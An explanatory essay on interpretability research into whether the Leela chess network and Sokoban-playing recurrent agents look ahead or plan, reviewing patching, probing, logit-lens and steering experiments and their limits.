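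This is the closest thing in the study to a transition model. The heads seem to encode how pieces move in general, and Leela seems to apply them to a piece that hasn't arrived yet. But the evidence is indirect. Piece movement heads probably have many simpler uses, such as finding which squares a piece attacks now, and the experiment doesn't show that Leela constructs the future position as a whole. The researchers also ran it only on puzzles with lines longer than three moves, so that there would still be consequences to analyse after the third move. This excluded most of the puzzles, including the knight sacrifice, because they end at the third move.

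### Reading the third move with a probe

Patching and ablation show that the third move's target square matters, but not that Leela's activations identify the move itself. To test that, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe modelled on L12H12. The head compares the activations on two squares to decide how much information to pass between them, and the probe makes the same kind of comparison with weights of its own. Given the target square $t_1$ of the first move, which Leela's output provides, it assigns each square $y$ a probability of being the target $t_3$ of the third:

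$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \operatorname{softmax}_y\left(h_y^\top U^\top V h_{t_1} + c\right)$$

Here $h_y$ is the list of activations on square $y$, $U$ and $V$ are learned matrices, and $c$ is a learned constant. The softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities. A second probe of the same form then predicts which square the piece comes from.

The researchers trained the probes on 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the rest. Accuracy mostly rose from layer to layer and peaked after layer 12, where the probe correctly predicted the target square of the best move two turns ahead in 92% of the test puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the experiment, they got 90%.

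The same kind of probe reached only 15% accuracy on the copy of Leela with random weights. Guessing among 64 squares would give less than 2%, so even a random network preserves some information about the board that the probe can use. The gap between 15% and 92% must come from what Leela learned in training.

Leela may not have learned to compute the third move itself. It might compute useful facts about each square, such as which pieces attack it, and the probe might combine these into a prediction that Leela never makes. Comparing Leela with a randomly weighted network can't rule this out, because the random network doesn't compute such facts either. Jenner told Filan that if the probe had been the only result, he would have been worried about any claim about the mechanism.

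The team also tried to use the probe to intervene. Subtracting its direction from the activations often made Leela play worse, but so did random changes. They did not show that adding a direction could make Leela choose a different move. The evidence that Leela uses its representation of the third move therefore comes from patching and ablation, which mostly made the correct move less likely. Steering Leela towards a different move of the team's choice would have been more convincing.

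### The knight sacrifice, layer by layer

Sandmann and colleagues later followed the same knight puzzle through the network with a method called the logit lens. They switched off everything the layers after a certain point would add and sent the activations from that point to the policy head. This gives the move probabilities Leela would output if it stopped computing there.

| After layer | Knight to g6 | Strongest other move |
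|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1% | Rook to c4, 69.4% |
| 8 | 10.8% | Rook to c4, 14.9% |
| 9 | 14.7% | Queen to e6, 13.5% |
| 10 | 16.2% | Queen to e6, 13.5% |
| 11 | 35.3% | Knight to e6, 10.5% |
| 12 | 53.1% | Queen to d3, 9.8% |
| 13 | 33.2% | Pawn to h4, 17.7% |
| 14 (output) | 70.7% | Pawn to a4, 5.8% |

In the first half of the network, the sacrifice ranks far below the top move. From layer 4 to layer 8, the leading move is rook to c4, which attacks the black queen and makes sense without look-ahead. The sacrifice takes a narrow lead after layer 9, and its score more than doubles in layer 11.

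The timing roughly matches the other experiments. Across the puzzle set, the third move's target square is most important around layers 10 and 11, and the first move's target is most important after layer 12. L12H12 acts in layer 12, where the sacrifice rises from 35% to 53%. However, the rise from 16% to 35% comes one layer earlier, so L12H12 can't be responsible for it. Other components must also support the knight move, and Jenner and colleagues expected that further heads carry information back from later moves.

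The table should be read with caution, because the policy head was trained on the final layer's activations. A low number after layer 8 shows only that the activations there don't yet lead the policy head to favour the knight move. They may still contain information about the mate. The drop after layer 13 is odd, because the quiet pawn move that gains there would put a white pawn on h4, the square the rook needs. In this puzzle the sacrifice recovers in the last layer, but in some others a correct move that leads in the middle of the network falls behind by the end.

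### Calculation or a very good pattern?

The commenter who preferred the pattern account thought that no experiment of this kind could settle whether Leela looks ahead, because Leela must process the relevant information somewhere if it solves these puzzles, and finding that information doesn't tell us how it got there. Jenner replied that some of the evidence, mainly the attention heads, points to mechanisms that Leela shares across a broad range of positions. That is a reasonable answer to the narrowest version of the objection, that Leela has a separate rule for each mating pattern, since there would be no obvious reason for separate rules to use the same rook heads every time. But Jenner placed Leela somewhere in the middle between simple patterns and a fully general algorithm.

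The commenter proposed a different experiment, which would train a network both to choose moves and to predict whether a position contains a forced mate, but remove one tactical theme from the training data for the mate predictions only. The network would still learn to play the right moves in positions with that theme. If it looks ahead, it could follow those moves to the end and recognise the mate. If it relies on patterns, it should miss the mate, because it never learned that this pattern leads to one.

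Jenner expected the network to predict the mate anyway, at least for a narrow theme, because both outputs would share most of their computation. If he is right, success would be hard to interpret. Leela's own two outputs, its choice of move and its estimate of the chance of winning, do share a lot of computation. Jenner and colleagues repeated their patching and ablation experiments using the value head's estimate and got similar results, with L12H12 about as important as it was for the choice of move.

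Even if Leela looks ahead, the algorithm is still unknown. Jenner described two possibilities to Filan. Leela might start from an attractive future move, such as a mate, and look for a move that prepares it. Or it might take several possible first moves, find a good continuation for each, and judge each move by its continuation. The second would be much closer to search. These experiments can't distinguish between the two, because they follow only one line in each puzzle. Cruz has since examined longer lines and positions with two good moves.

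It is also unclear what Leela does in positions where the experiments find no evidence of look-ahead. Jenner guessed that some look-ahead always happens, because it is probably hard for a network to switch a circuit off completely, but that heuristics alone are often enough to choose the move. Ablation can't easily test this, because if heuristics already give the right answer, ablation has no visible effect whether or not there was any look-ahead to remove.

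In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) criticised earlier work for covering only local concepts or particular attention heads, because understanding the algorithm would mean tracing much more of the network. They built simpler substitutes for all the attention and MLP blocks of a newer Leela network and used them to trace how features of the position lead to a move. In one position, they could trace how information about the squares a bishop controls and about a rook's defence affected the probability of a queen move. But the method produces a separate map for each position and move, and nobody has yet turned such maps into a general description of how Leela looks ahead.

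## How deep is Leela's look-ahead, and does it decide the move?

The original patching, ablation and probing experiments focused on the third move of a single winning line. Cruz used the same methods on the same network to study later moves, and then positions with two good moves.

### Sorting puzzles by shared squares

Because L12H12 works best when the first two moves land on the same square, Cruz labelled each puzzle with one digit per move, giving moves that land on the same square the same digit. The first move's target square is 1, and each new square gets the next number. The knight sacrifice is a 112, because the knight and the capturing pawn both land on g6 and the rook then lands on h4. If all three moves land on different squares, the puzzle is a 123. In a five-move line labelled 11223, a piece is captured on the square it just moved to, as on g6, then the same happens on a second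 square, and the fifth move lands on a third.

Among three-move puzzles, L12H12 is the most important head only in type 112. In type 111, where everything happens on one square, two heads in layer 11 matter more. No single head has a strong effect in type 122 or 123. In five-move puzzles, another head, L12H17, often does the same job as L12H12, and in some types it matters more. Unlike L12H12, it is more active when the line doesn't end in mate. L12H12 alone can't explain look-ahead in a large share of the puzzles.

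### The fifth move and the seventh

The fifth move in a line is the player's third. In most five-move types, patching that move's target square lowers the log-odds of the correct first move. The effect is strong in type 11223, moderate in 11234 and barely visible in 11233.

The third move's effect follows the same order, strongest in 112, then 123, then 122. At both depths, a future move has the most influence when the two moves just before it landed on the same square, and the least when it lands on the square the opponent has just moved to. L12H12 roughly follows this rule too, and in type 11223 it carries information directly from the fifth move's square to the first's.

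Cruz suggests that Leela uses similar mechanisms at different depths. If so, this is further evidence against a separate stored rule for each tactic. But he identified this pattern from the same results that support it, and it doesn't always hold. In type 12334, for example, L12H12 mainly carries information from the third move's square, whereas the pattern predicts the fifth move's.

Evidence for the seventh move is much weaker. Long puzzles are rare, so Cruz loosened the filter to collect about 2,200 of them. He allowed puzzles where the weak network gave the correct first move a probability of up to 20%, and he dropped the condition that the opponent's reply be obvious. In type 1123456, patching the seventh move's square has only a small effect, and a probe identifies that square only slightly better than it does in a network with random weights. The paper's abstract describes information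 about the board "up to seven moves ahead", counting both players' turns, so the seventh move is the player's fourth. Cruz places the seventh move near the limit of what Leela can do.

In type 12345, the probe predicts the fourth move, which is the opponent's, less accurately than the player's fifth. That is odd if Leela works through the line one move at a time, since the fifth move depends on the fourth. It could mean that Leela represents its own attractive future moves more directly than the replies that lead to them.

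### Positions with two good lines

To see whether Leela considers alternatives, Cruz searched a database of about four million puzzles for positions where the network hesitates between two first moves, and set these conditions:

- Leela gives each of the two first moves a probability of at least 30%.
- After either first move, it gives its preferred reply at least 70%, and the same for the third move.
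- One of the two lines is the principal variation, and it doesn't end in mate.
- The first and third moves of the two lines land on four different squares.

Only 609 puzzles met these and a few further conditions. The types for which he shows results contain between 36 and 111 puzzles each.

For each puzzle, he made a corrupted board that spoils the first moves of both lines, A and B, then patched one square at a time from that board into the original run. Patching the target of B's first move consistently made Leela more likely to choose A, and vice versa. This is unsurprising, since the policy head uses that square to score B. A more informative result is that patching the target of B's third move often raised the odds of A's first move, although neither of A's moves touches that square. The same was true with A and B swapped.

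So information about both continuations is present in one forward pass, and it affects the choice of move. This is good evidence that Leela represents more than one candidate line, at least in positions where its policy does not clearly favor one move. It is weaker evidence that Leela compares them. The policy head turns its scores into probabilities that add up to 100%, so lowering one move's score raises the probabilities of the others. Suppose A and B each have 45%, and a patch halves B's weight before normalization. A's probability rises to 58%, even though A's score has not changed.

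The ablation results suggest that this is roughly what happens. In puzzles where both lines fit L12H12's preferred pattern, the head carries information from A's third move to A's first and from B's third to B's first, but little between the lines. Leela seems to compute support for each move separately and compare them at the final step. There may be exceptions. In a few positions that Cruz built by hand, with two different mates in two, L12H12 also connected the third move of one line with the first move of the other. But these positions are very unusual, and Leela didn't always find either mate.

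He acknowledges that he can't say whether any of this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. He also noticed that L12H12 mainly links the squares of the best line even in some puzzles where Leela plays another move, which bears on whether look-ahead decides the move.

### A move choice from every layer

Sandmann and colleagues studied such failures on a large scale. Their main tool is the logit lens, which produced the layer-by-layer table for the knight sacrifice. In many transformers, each layer just adds its result to a running total, so researchers can send the total to the output stage early. This usual version doesn't work on Leela, because Leela also rescales the total after each layer. Sandmann and colleagues therefore switch off the later layers but keep the rescaling, so that the activations reach the policy head in roughly the form it normally receives.

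Training can produce a better translation from middle layers to outputs, but it does so by making each layer's reading agree with the final answer, and the disagreements are the object of study here.

To check that the readings are meaningful, the researchers treated each layer as a separate chess player. These players competed in a tournament whose games began from 200 standard openings, and they also played other programs on Lichess. Ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score about 76% of the available points.

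| Policy read after | Tournament rating | Lichess blitz rating |
|---|---|---|
| Input encoding | 351 | 545 |
| Layer 0 | 609 | 631 |
| Layer 5 | 993 | 815 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 | 860 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 | 946 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 | 1205 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 | 1482 |
| Layer 14 (output) | 2268 | 2099 |

Strength rises quickly up to layer 5, hardly changes until about layer 10, and then climbs steeply. The last layer alone adds almost 600 Elo points in the tournament. With a lead that large, the full network should score about 97% against the version that stops one layer earlier.

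The late climb in rating starts roughly where the look-ahead heads act, in layers 11 to 13. This is consistent with look-ahead contributing to strength, but many other computations could improve in the same layers. The low ratings in the middle layers don't prove that little is happening there.

Early layers tend to favour captures, and checks become more prominent later. Across ordinary positions, a middle layer's ranking of the moves has almost no correlation with the final ranking, yet its probabilities are about as concentrated as the final ones. Leela repeatedly reorders the moves rather than gradually sharpening a vague version of its final choice, and a good move that leads at one layer can lose its place later.

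### Forgotten puzzles

A "forgotten puzzle" is one where the correct move has the highest probability at some middle layer but not in the output. In one example, Black can capture on f1 with the queen, which gives check and forces mate on the next move. The capture's probability falls from 88.3% after layer 12 to 30.6% after layer 13 and 5.8% in the output, where a quiet queen move to c8 is the top choice at 37.0%. According to the chess engine Stockfish, every move other than the capture loses.

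Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles using much the same filter as Jenner and colleagues, who had kept only puzzles that Leela solves. Sandmann and colleagues also required Leela to find the rest of the winning line when given the first move. With the same filter they found 23,601 solved puzzles, so forgetting is fairly common among difficult tactical positions. It is rarer among puzzles in general. In a broader set of 10,000, Leela solves 88.6%, and the reported figures imply that it forgets roughly 450.

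The researchers repeated the original three kinds of experiment on these positions and found similar but somewhat weaker evidence of look-ahead. The third move's target square again had an unusually large effect, L12H12 again carried information back from it, and a probe could identify the third move in up to 79% of cases, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In the queen example, setting the single L12H12 entry between the third and first moves to zero cut the correct move's remaining probability from 5.8% to 1.0%, so look-ahead was still supporting the capture, but too weakly for Leela to choose it.

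These figures are mostly averages, so they don't show that look-ahead operates in all 8,648 positions. The researchers could run the patching test on 5,597 of them. They counted look-ahead as present if patching the third move's square had a larger effect than 95% of patches to random squares. By that standard, it was present in 85.9% of the positions tested.

Even there, something simpler than look-ahead might have ranked the correct move first. About 78% of the correct first moves in the forgotten set are captures, which early layers already tend to rate highly. The queen capture on f1 was the top move after layer 0, at 45.7%, long before the layers that contain the look-ahead heads. Its rise from 60.3% to 88.3% in layer 12, which contains L12H12, seems more likely to come from look-ahead.

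To measure how often the middle layers depend on look-ahead, Sandmann and colleagues took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move still ranked first after layer 13. Setting the one L12H12 entry to zero removed the move from first place in 29.9% of them, while setting the head's other 4,095 entries to zero did so in only 9.8%. A head in layer 13 partly duplicates L12H12, and when they set the matching entries in both heads to zero, the figure rose from 29.9% to 44.4%. Both of these figures are lower bounds, since the information may also travel by other routes. They show that Leela needed look-ahead for its intermediate solution in at least a substantial minority of these puzzles.

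### What the value head adds

In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, Leela's value head gives a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move Leela chose. This comparison requires extra forward passes, in which the network evaluates the position after each move. It therefore doesn't show that the value head had already identified the correct move when Leela chose a different one.

On the puzzle position itself, the value head misses the win, with average estimates of 21.6% for a win, 42.1% for a draw and 36.3% for a loss. After the correct move, the win estimate rises to 75.6%. The value head and the policy head therefore agree before the move, and both are wrong. The 97.0% figure shows that Leela can usually distinguish the two resulting positions once they are on the board, but not that the first forward pass contained that judgement.

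### A learned preference for safe play

The moves that replace the correct ones have something in common. In the forgotten set, 87.3% of the solutions involve a sacrifice, and most start with a check or a capture. In 68.3% of cases Leela plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that Leela had learned a general preference for safe play, which they call a safety prior. (They mean safety in the chess player's sense, such as a well-protected king.)

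They measured this preference with the hand-written evaluation terms of an old version of Stockfish, which score a position for king safety, threats and so on. For a term $c$, a position $s$ and a layer $\ell$, they calculated

$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\bigl[c(s_m)-c(s)\bigr]$$

Here $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability that layer $\ell$ gives to move $m$, and $s_m$ is the position after the move. The result is the expected change in the term if the layer chose the move. Across 10,000 positions from ordinary engine games, early and middle layers favoured attacking the opponent's king and creating threats. Late layers shifted towards protecting Leela's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

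To test whether this shift causes the errors, the researchers looked for the direction in the activations that most increases each preference, and added or subtracted it on all 64 squares. The best setting reduced the weight Leela gave to the opponent's threats after layer 13. They chose this setting using the general set of 10,000 puzzles, then tested it on forgotten puzzles they hadn't used to choose it. With this change, Leela solved 71.7% of them. Random directions of the same size, tuned in the same way, helped far less.

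This is stronger evidence than damage to a component, because the change makes the network play better, but it is harder to interpret. In the general set, the network with the same setting also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, where there was no earlier correct choice to restore. Puzzles reward bold moves, so pushing the network towards boldness will sometimes produce the right move even when look-ahead has not found it. With the change, Leela solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed, but failed 129 it had previously solved.

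The researchers checked whether they were simply steering towards captures, checks and sacrifices. Terms that separate such moves well from others do tend to steer better, but the three most effective safety terms worked better than this alone would predict. More direct support for their account came from steering at layer 2 instead. The correct move's probability then stayed close to its usual course through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain appeared only in the last layer. As they argue, steering early seems to have weakened the late override rather than helped Leela find a better solution. Exactly how the network implements the preference is still unknown.

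### Why they blame the network and not its target

Leela's policy head is trained to match the visits of a tree search rather than to solve puzzles, so if that search also missed the sacrifices, Leela's mistakes would be consistent with its training. Sandmann and colleagues ran the self-play search on every forgotten puzzle, with the settings of the run that had generated the training data. On average, the search put 93.1% of its visits on the correct move, and the correct move got the most visits in 99.4% of puzzles. If these positions had come up in training, the target would nearly always have favored the correct move.

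Measured by the training loss, the policy read after layer 13 is closer to that target than the final policy is in 77.5% of forgotten puzzles, but in only 7.3% of solved ones. So the last layer usually helps, and training would favor keeping it. A preference for safe moves is probably correct in most positions Leela learned from, but it carries over to rare ones where it is wrong.

I would put the conclusion slightly more narrowly than "the network is to blame".

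This rules out the training target as the cause, but not other parts of training. The researchers think these exact positions most likely never occurred in the training games, so the mix of training positions may be part of the cause. They also found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks, but tested the explanation on only one network.

In the full engine, search corrects most of these errors, but a network used without search has no such correction. The engine finds the correct first move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles when it searches 8 positions per move, and in 97.8% when it searches 800. If the search uses the move probabilities from layer 13 instead, the engine solves 75.3% with 8 positions. Sandmann and colleagues point to related cases in language models, where a correct answer can be read from the middle layers but the output is wrong.

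### Separate pathways for separate moves

Lin and colleagues studied BT4, a later and stronger Leela network, without choosing a particular head or square in advance. They replaced its MLPs with transcoders and its attention heads with many smaller units, each of which moves a single number between squares. Every layer has 16,384 features of each kind, with about 30 active per square. The replacements are imperfect, especially for attention in the middle layers.

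Switching off each of BT4's active features in turn shows how much each one changes a move's probability. Switching off the features with the largest effects, one by one, then shows which later features respond. The resulting network of features, called the move's "reasoning pathway", maps how BT4 arrives at the move.

One of their maps covers a knight sacrifice on g6 followed by rook mate on h4, the same combination as in the running example. Features for a rook attack are active on h4, and a later attention feature carries that information to g6. The map also includes a feature for the black pawn's control of g6, which lets the pawn capture the knight. This supports the earlier findings in a second network, using a method that didn't start from the third move's square.

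Their most detailed case is a position where BT4 misses a mate in one. White can mate by taking the h7 pawn with the queen, but BT4 gives this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1% for a queen capture on d7. BT4 solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles without search, so such misses are rare.

BT4 represents much of the information relevant to the mate. A white bishop on d3 protects the queen on h7, and three features carry this fact to h7. Black's rook doesn't defend h7, and BT4 represents the squares the rook covers. When the researchers copied the "covered by the rook" feature onto h7, the probability of the mate fell from 28.8% to 9.3%.

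White's own pawn on g2 seems to keep BT4 from choosing the mate, even though the pawn is irrelevant to it. Removing the pawn raises the mate's probability to 91.7%, and switching off the feature that detects the pawn raises it to 90.6%. Lin and colleagues think the pawn makes White's queen and king look well defended, which biases BT4 towards caution. This explanation is less certain than the pawn's effect, because steering the feature they regard as the link between the pawn and the queen's safety raised the mate's probability by only 3.6 percentage points. Also, the move BT4 preferred is a capture with check, not the quiet kind of move it prefers in most forgotten puzzles.

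Lin and colleagues also used these maps to compare the top two moves in each position. They took the 100 most influential features for each move and divided the number of features in both sets by the number in either. The average overlap was 7.05%, or about 13 shared features, compared with 0.17% for random sets. It was 13.7% when both moves started from the same square. Switching off a feature also affected later features in its own pathway much more than those in the other move's pathway. They conclude that BT4 reasons about candidate moves in parallel.

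Part of this separation comes from the network's design. The policy head computes each move's score from that move's own two squares, so information about two different moves has to end up in different places. Lin and colleagues find that the influential features do gather on those squares in the last layers. The separation is sharpest, with an overlap of 1.63%, in positions where the top move leads by at least 80 percentage points. The second move can have at most 10% in these positions, so it is hardly a serious candidate. Positions where the top two moves are within 20 points of each other are more relevant, and the overlap there is 8.39%.

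### Is parallel scoring a form of search?

Leela's look-ahead arguably does decide its move. Leela gives each candidate move its own computation, and in Cruz's two-line puzzles that computation includes some information about the follow-up. The output then favours the move with the highest score. This could be described as a very shallow search that follows one line for each candidate.

Scoring all the legal moves at once and choosing the highest isn't enough to count as search, since every policy network of this kind can do that. The logit lens produces a full set of scores even before Leela's first layer, and a player that uses them has a rating of 351. That player isn't searching, because no information has yet passed between squares. In a search, a move scores well because the search has evaluated what it leads to, whereas Leela's score for a move can combine the result of look-ahead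 with a bias toward captures or against risk. Nothing found so far separates these influences before the final comparison.

The forgotten puzzles give some evidence that Leela doesn't choose moves by comparing the positions they lead to. If it did, and judged those positions as its value head does, it would reject its own choice in 97.0% of these puzzles. Leela's win estimates for the puzzle positions are also evidence against this. A search that found the winning move would give the position roughly the value of that move, but Leela's estimated chance of winning is 21.6% before the move and 75.6% after it. Sandmann and colleagues calculated that an average over all the moves, weighted by the policy head's probabilities, would give an estimate of 23.0%, very close to the actual 21.6%.

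These puzzles were chosen because Leela fails them, so they can't show that it never compares outcomes. But in the puzzles it solves, its estimated chance of winning is also much lower before the correct move than after it, at 63.0% against 88.6%.

A more direct test would change Leela's representation of how good one line's outcome is, without changing the moves in that line, and see whether Leela chooses a different move. None of the three studies does this, and it isn't obvious where such a representation would be. Lin and colleagues found features in BT4's last layer that are active when the position as a whole is very good or very bad for the player to move. But these features are active across the entire board, so they don't represent the value of any particular candidate move.

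## Do agents trained only on reward form plans in Sokoban?

Leela's policy head learned from the results of a look-ahead search, whereas a Sokoban agent learns only from reward. In Sokoban, a short-sighted move can make the puzzle unsolvable.

### A puzzle with permanent mistakes

The player pushes a box by walking into it. A box in a corner can never move again, because the player can't get behind it, and a box against an outer wall can only slide along that wall. Other mistakes only cause trouble later. A box pushed into a corridor may cut the player off from the boxes beyond it, and a box pushed to the nearest target may take the only target another box could reach. Solving Sokoban levels of arbitrary size is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the level's size. The levels in these studies are small, but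 pushing each box to the nearest target still often fails.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained agents on 900,000 such levels. The agent gets 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing one off, and gets 10 for completing the level. Each step also has a small cost, which Guez and colleagues list as 0.01 and Taufeeque and colleagues set to 0.1 when they later trained their own copy. So the reward isn't purely for the outcome, since placing a single box already earns something, and this makes short-sighted play more tempting. Training also discounts later rewards by 3% per step. A completion bonus 30 steps away, about the length of a typical solution, is therefore worth only

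$$10 \times 0.97^{30} \approx 4$$

points. An agent that takes 1 point now by putting a box on the wrong target still loses out, but by less than the raw numbers suggest.

The network, called the DRC, has three layers laid out like the board. For every square, each layer stores 32 numbers, called the cell state, and updates them using information from that square and the eight around it. One run through the three layers is called a "tick". The network performs three ticks before each action, for a total of nine layer updates. The third layer's output feeds back into the first layer at the next tick. Each tick also sends a summary of the whole board to every square. After the third tick, a few ordinary layers turn the grid into a probability for each of the four moves and an estimate of future reward. The cell states carry over to the next step of the game.

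### More time, more solved levels

Guez and colleagues took what they called a behaviourist approach. They asked what an agent that plans should be able to do, rather than looking inside the network. Such an agent should handle situations it hasn't seen, learn from a fairly small amount of data, and do better when it has more time to think.

Their agent, the DRC, did all of this. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of new levels of the easiest grade. Networks with some planning structure built in solved fewer. One that simulates future moves with a learned model solved 84%, and one structured like a search tree solved 57%. When the DRC was trained on only 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on those it had trained on. For a smaller version, with one layer and one tick, the gap was 33.5 points. The DRC had trained only on levels with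 four boxes, but its success rate fell by just 3.5% on levels with seven.

To test the effect of thinking time, they held trained agents still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The success rate rose by about 5% on medium-difficulty levels, each of which a weaker agent had failed ten times. A recurrent network whose memory isn't arranged as a grid showed no such gain. Taufeeque and colleagues later found that six extra thinking steps raised the success rate by 4.7%, and that it declined slightly beyond 16 steps.

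As with other behavioural tests, none of this proves that the network plans. An ordinary convolutional network with no memory solved 92% of the same easy levels, and a deeper one solved 96%, so an agent can score highly without deliberating over many steps. The network might use the extra time to work out which squares are traps, without planning where the boxes should go.

Guez and colleagues knew that their tests didn't identify the mechanism behind the agent's foresight. They asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly, and chose to measure the foresight rather than what produces it. This choice is sensible if we only care how well the agent plays, but it doesn't tell us whether the network represents any future action.

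### An arrow on every square

Bush and colleagues looked for such representations. Since the network stores separate numbers for each square, they guessed that it would also store its plan square by square, and they defined two facts to look for:

- Agent approach direction: the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square.
- Box push direction: the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

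Each fact has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. If the agent will push a box to the right along a corridor, the box push direction is "right" on every square the box will leave. As the box leaves each square, the value there changes to "never", unless the agent will push another box off the same square later. The correct values depend on all the agent's later moves, so the researchers could only fill them in after the level was over.

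The researchers trained linear probes on 3,000 levels and tested them on 1,000 others. The smallest probes had 160 weights and used only the network's 32 activations for the square being predicted, yet they did far better than probes given the raw board. When both kinds of probe were also given the eight surrounding squares, the raw-board probes improved a lot, but the probes on the network's activations hardly improved. The information about a square's future is therefore mostly in that square's own activations. A linear probe of this size can't work out a route from one square's activations, so the network must have done most of that computation. This result is clearer than the one for Leela, where the probe might have put the answer together itself.

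The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, tend to form connected paths from boxes to targets, and often show a complete solution very early in the level. Bush and colleagues found fewer mistakes in the predicted box routes than in the agent's predicted path, and the mistakes were nearly always corrected at later steps. They suspect that the network first works out where the boxes should go and then fills in the agent's path where needed.

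The researchers also tested the network on levels unlike any in training. It still drew routes from boxes to targets when there was no player on the board, and when there were five or six boxes. When a wall added partway through a level blocked an obvious route, the network changed the route to go around it. Walls are never added partway through a level in training, so a memorized sequence of moves would fail here, and the network must be taking into account where boxes can go. But these are a small number of handmade examples, and some are hard to explain. In some of the levels without a player, the network formed a plan and then lost it many steps later.

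The agent's plan also gets closer to what it later does when the network has more time to compute. Bush and colleagues held the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 levels, which gave the network 15 extra ticks, and read its plan after each tick. The F1 score of the predictions rose over the 15 ticks, so the network was still changing its plan while nothing on the board changed. This score measures how well the early plan matches the agent's later behavior, not whether the plan is any good. A network that immediately settled on a bad route and stuck to it would score well from the start.

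### Steering the agent onto the longer route

To test whether the agent follows these representations, Bush and colleagues built levels with two solutions, one short and one long. The agent normally takes the short one. In one set, the agent can walk to the boxes by a short or a long path. In the other, three boxes are next to their targets, and the agent can push the fourth to its target by a short or a long route. The researchers made 25 levels of each kind and used rotations and reflections to turn them into 200.

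They steered the network by adding the probe's weights to its cell state:

1. On squares along the short route, add the direction for "never", and repeat this at every step.
2. On one square at the start of the long route, add the direction that leads along it.
3. Stop the second change once the agent, or the box, has moved on from that square.
4. Count a success only if the agent solves the level by the long route.

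For comparison, they did the same with random directions of similar size.

| Layer changed | Agent path, probe direction | Agent path, random direction | Box path, probe direction | Box path, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random directions succeed surprisingly often, and their success rates vary widely. This is probably because there are only two routes, so anything that steers the agent away from the short one is likely to send it down the other. The box paths in the third layer are therefore the most convincing case, where the success rate is 80.6%, compared with 4.1% for random directions.

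The researchers marked only the first square of the long route, so the network had to supply the rest. In the examples they show, the arrows after four steps run along the long route, as if the network had made a new plan around the change. They also used the method to encourage the correct solution in levels that the agent normally fails, and the results were again consistent with the agent acting on these representations. There is no equivalent experiment for Leela.

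So the network has a plan and acts on it. Researchers disagree about whether it compares several plans before choosing one.

### Lower success rates on harder levels

Taufeeque and colleagues ran similar experiments on their own DRC, a network with 1.29 million weights that they trained for two billion steps. The two studies aren't fully independent, because they share an author and Taufeeque's team adapted some of its probe design from Bush and colleagues. But Taufeeque's team used a separate network and much harder levels. They trained and tested their probes on Sokoban's standard "hard" set, where greedy play fails, and left out the first five steps of each level because the plan is still forming then.

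The probe for box directions had an F1 score of 86.4%, compared with 72.3% for the probe for the agent's own directions. The box probe correctly predicted more than 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened, which is longer than the 30 or so steps it takes to solve a typical easy level.

Changing the network's activations so that the probe predicted a different direction for a box made the agent push it that way in 49.3% of cases on average. The best-case figure was 82.5%, for which the researchers tried all three alternative directions for a box and counted a success if at least one worked without getting the box stuck.

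The results differ from the 80.6% and 98.8% of Bush and colleagues largely because of the levels. In Bush and colleagues' handmade levels, the long route is slower but still works. In a hard level, most pushes in a different direction are bad, and many make the level unsolvable. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the agent tends to ignore a change that would push a box against a wall if the box later has to come away from it. They also changed only the square where the box currently was, leaving the old plan in the rest of the grid, whereas Bush and colleagues marked a whole route as closed and kept it closed. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped steering the agent along a poor route, it usually worked out a better one and took it.

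An agent that checks where a push leads would resist bad instructions in this way. But as the researchers note, so might a network that malfunctions when one square contradicts its neighbours. We therefore can't infer from the 49.3% figure how much of the resistance comes from checking where pushes lead.

The two studies also differ in how often they could change the agent's own directions successfully, and this difference is easier to explain. The change worked almost every time for Bush and colleagues, but only 7.1% of the time for Taufeeque and colleagues, or 20.7% in the best case. In the handmade levels, both walking paths lead to the same boxes, so the agent can switch paths without changing what it does with any box. In a hard level, the next box push largely determines where the agent has to walk. When Taufeeque and colleagues built a simple level with two equally good paths, the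 agent did follow changes to its own directions. They concluded that the network gives priority to the box plan and uses the walking directions as secondary guidance.

Taufeeque and colleagues criticized Bush and colleagues for evaluating their probes on toy levels. This is fair for the steering experiments, but Bush and colleagues measured the probes' predictions on ordinary, though easy, levels. Taufeeque and colleagues also say that steering had an effect on hard levels only when they used their more precise method, which cancels the probe's scores for the other directions as well.

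Another experiment tested whether the plan depends on the size of the training board. The last layers of the DRC accept only one size of grid, so the researchers replaced them with probes that read the next action from every square, then combined the results. They left the rest of the network unchanged. This version solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than the training board in both dimensions, some with three or four times the area. In a series of long zigzag corridors, it solved every level up to 15 by 15 squares but none beyond that, even with extra thinking time. The planning mechanism therefore works on boards larger than those it was trained on, but only up to a limited size.

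*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) later examined the same trained network in much more detail to find out how it builds the plan.

### Walking in circles to gain time

Taufeeque and colleagues also noticed that the agent sometimes walks in a small circle without touching a box. It loses 0.1 points per step and changes nothing on the board, so training should have removed the habit unless it was useful. They call it pacing, and their explanation is that it gives the network more ticks to work on its plan before it makes a push it can't undo.

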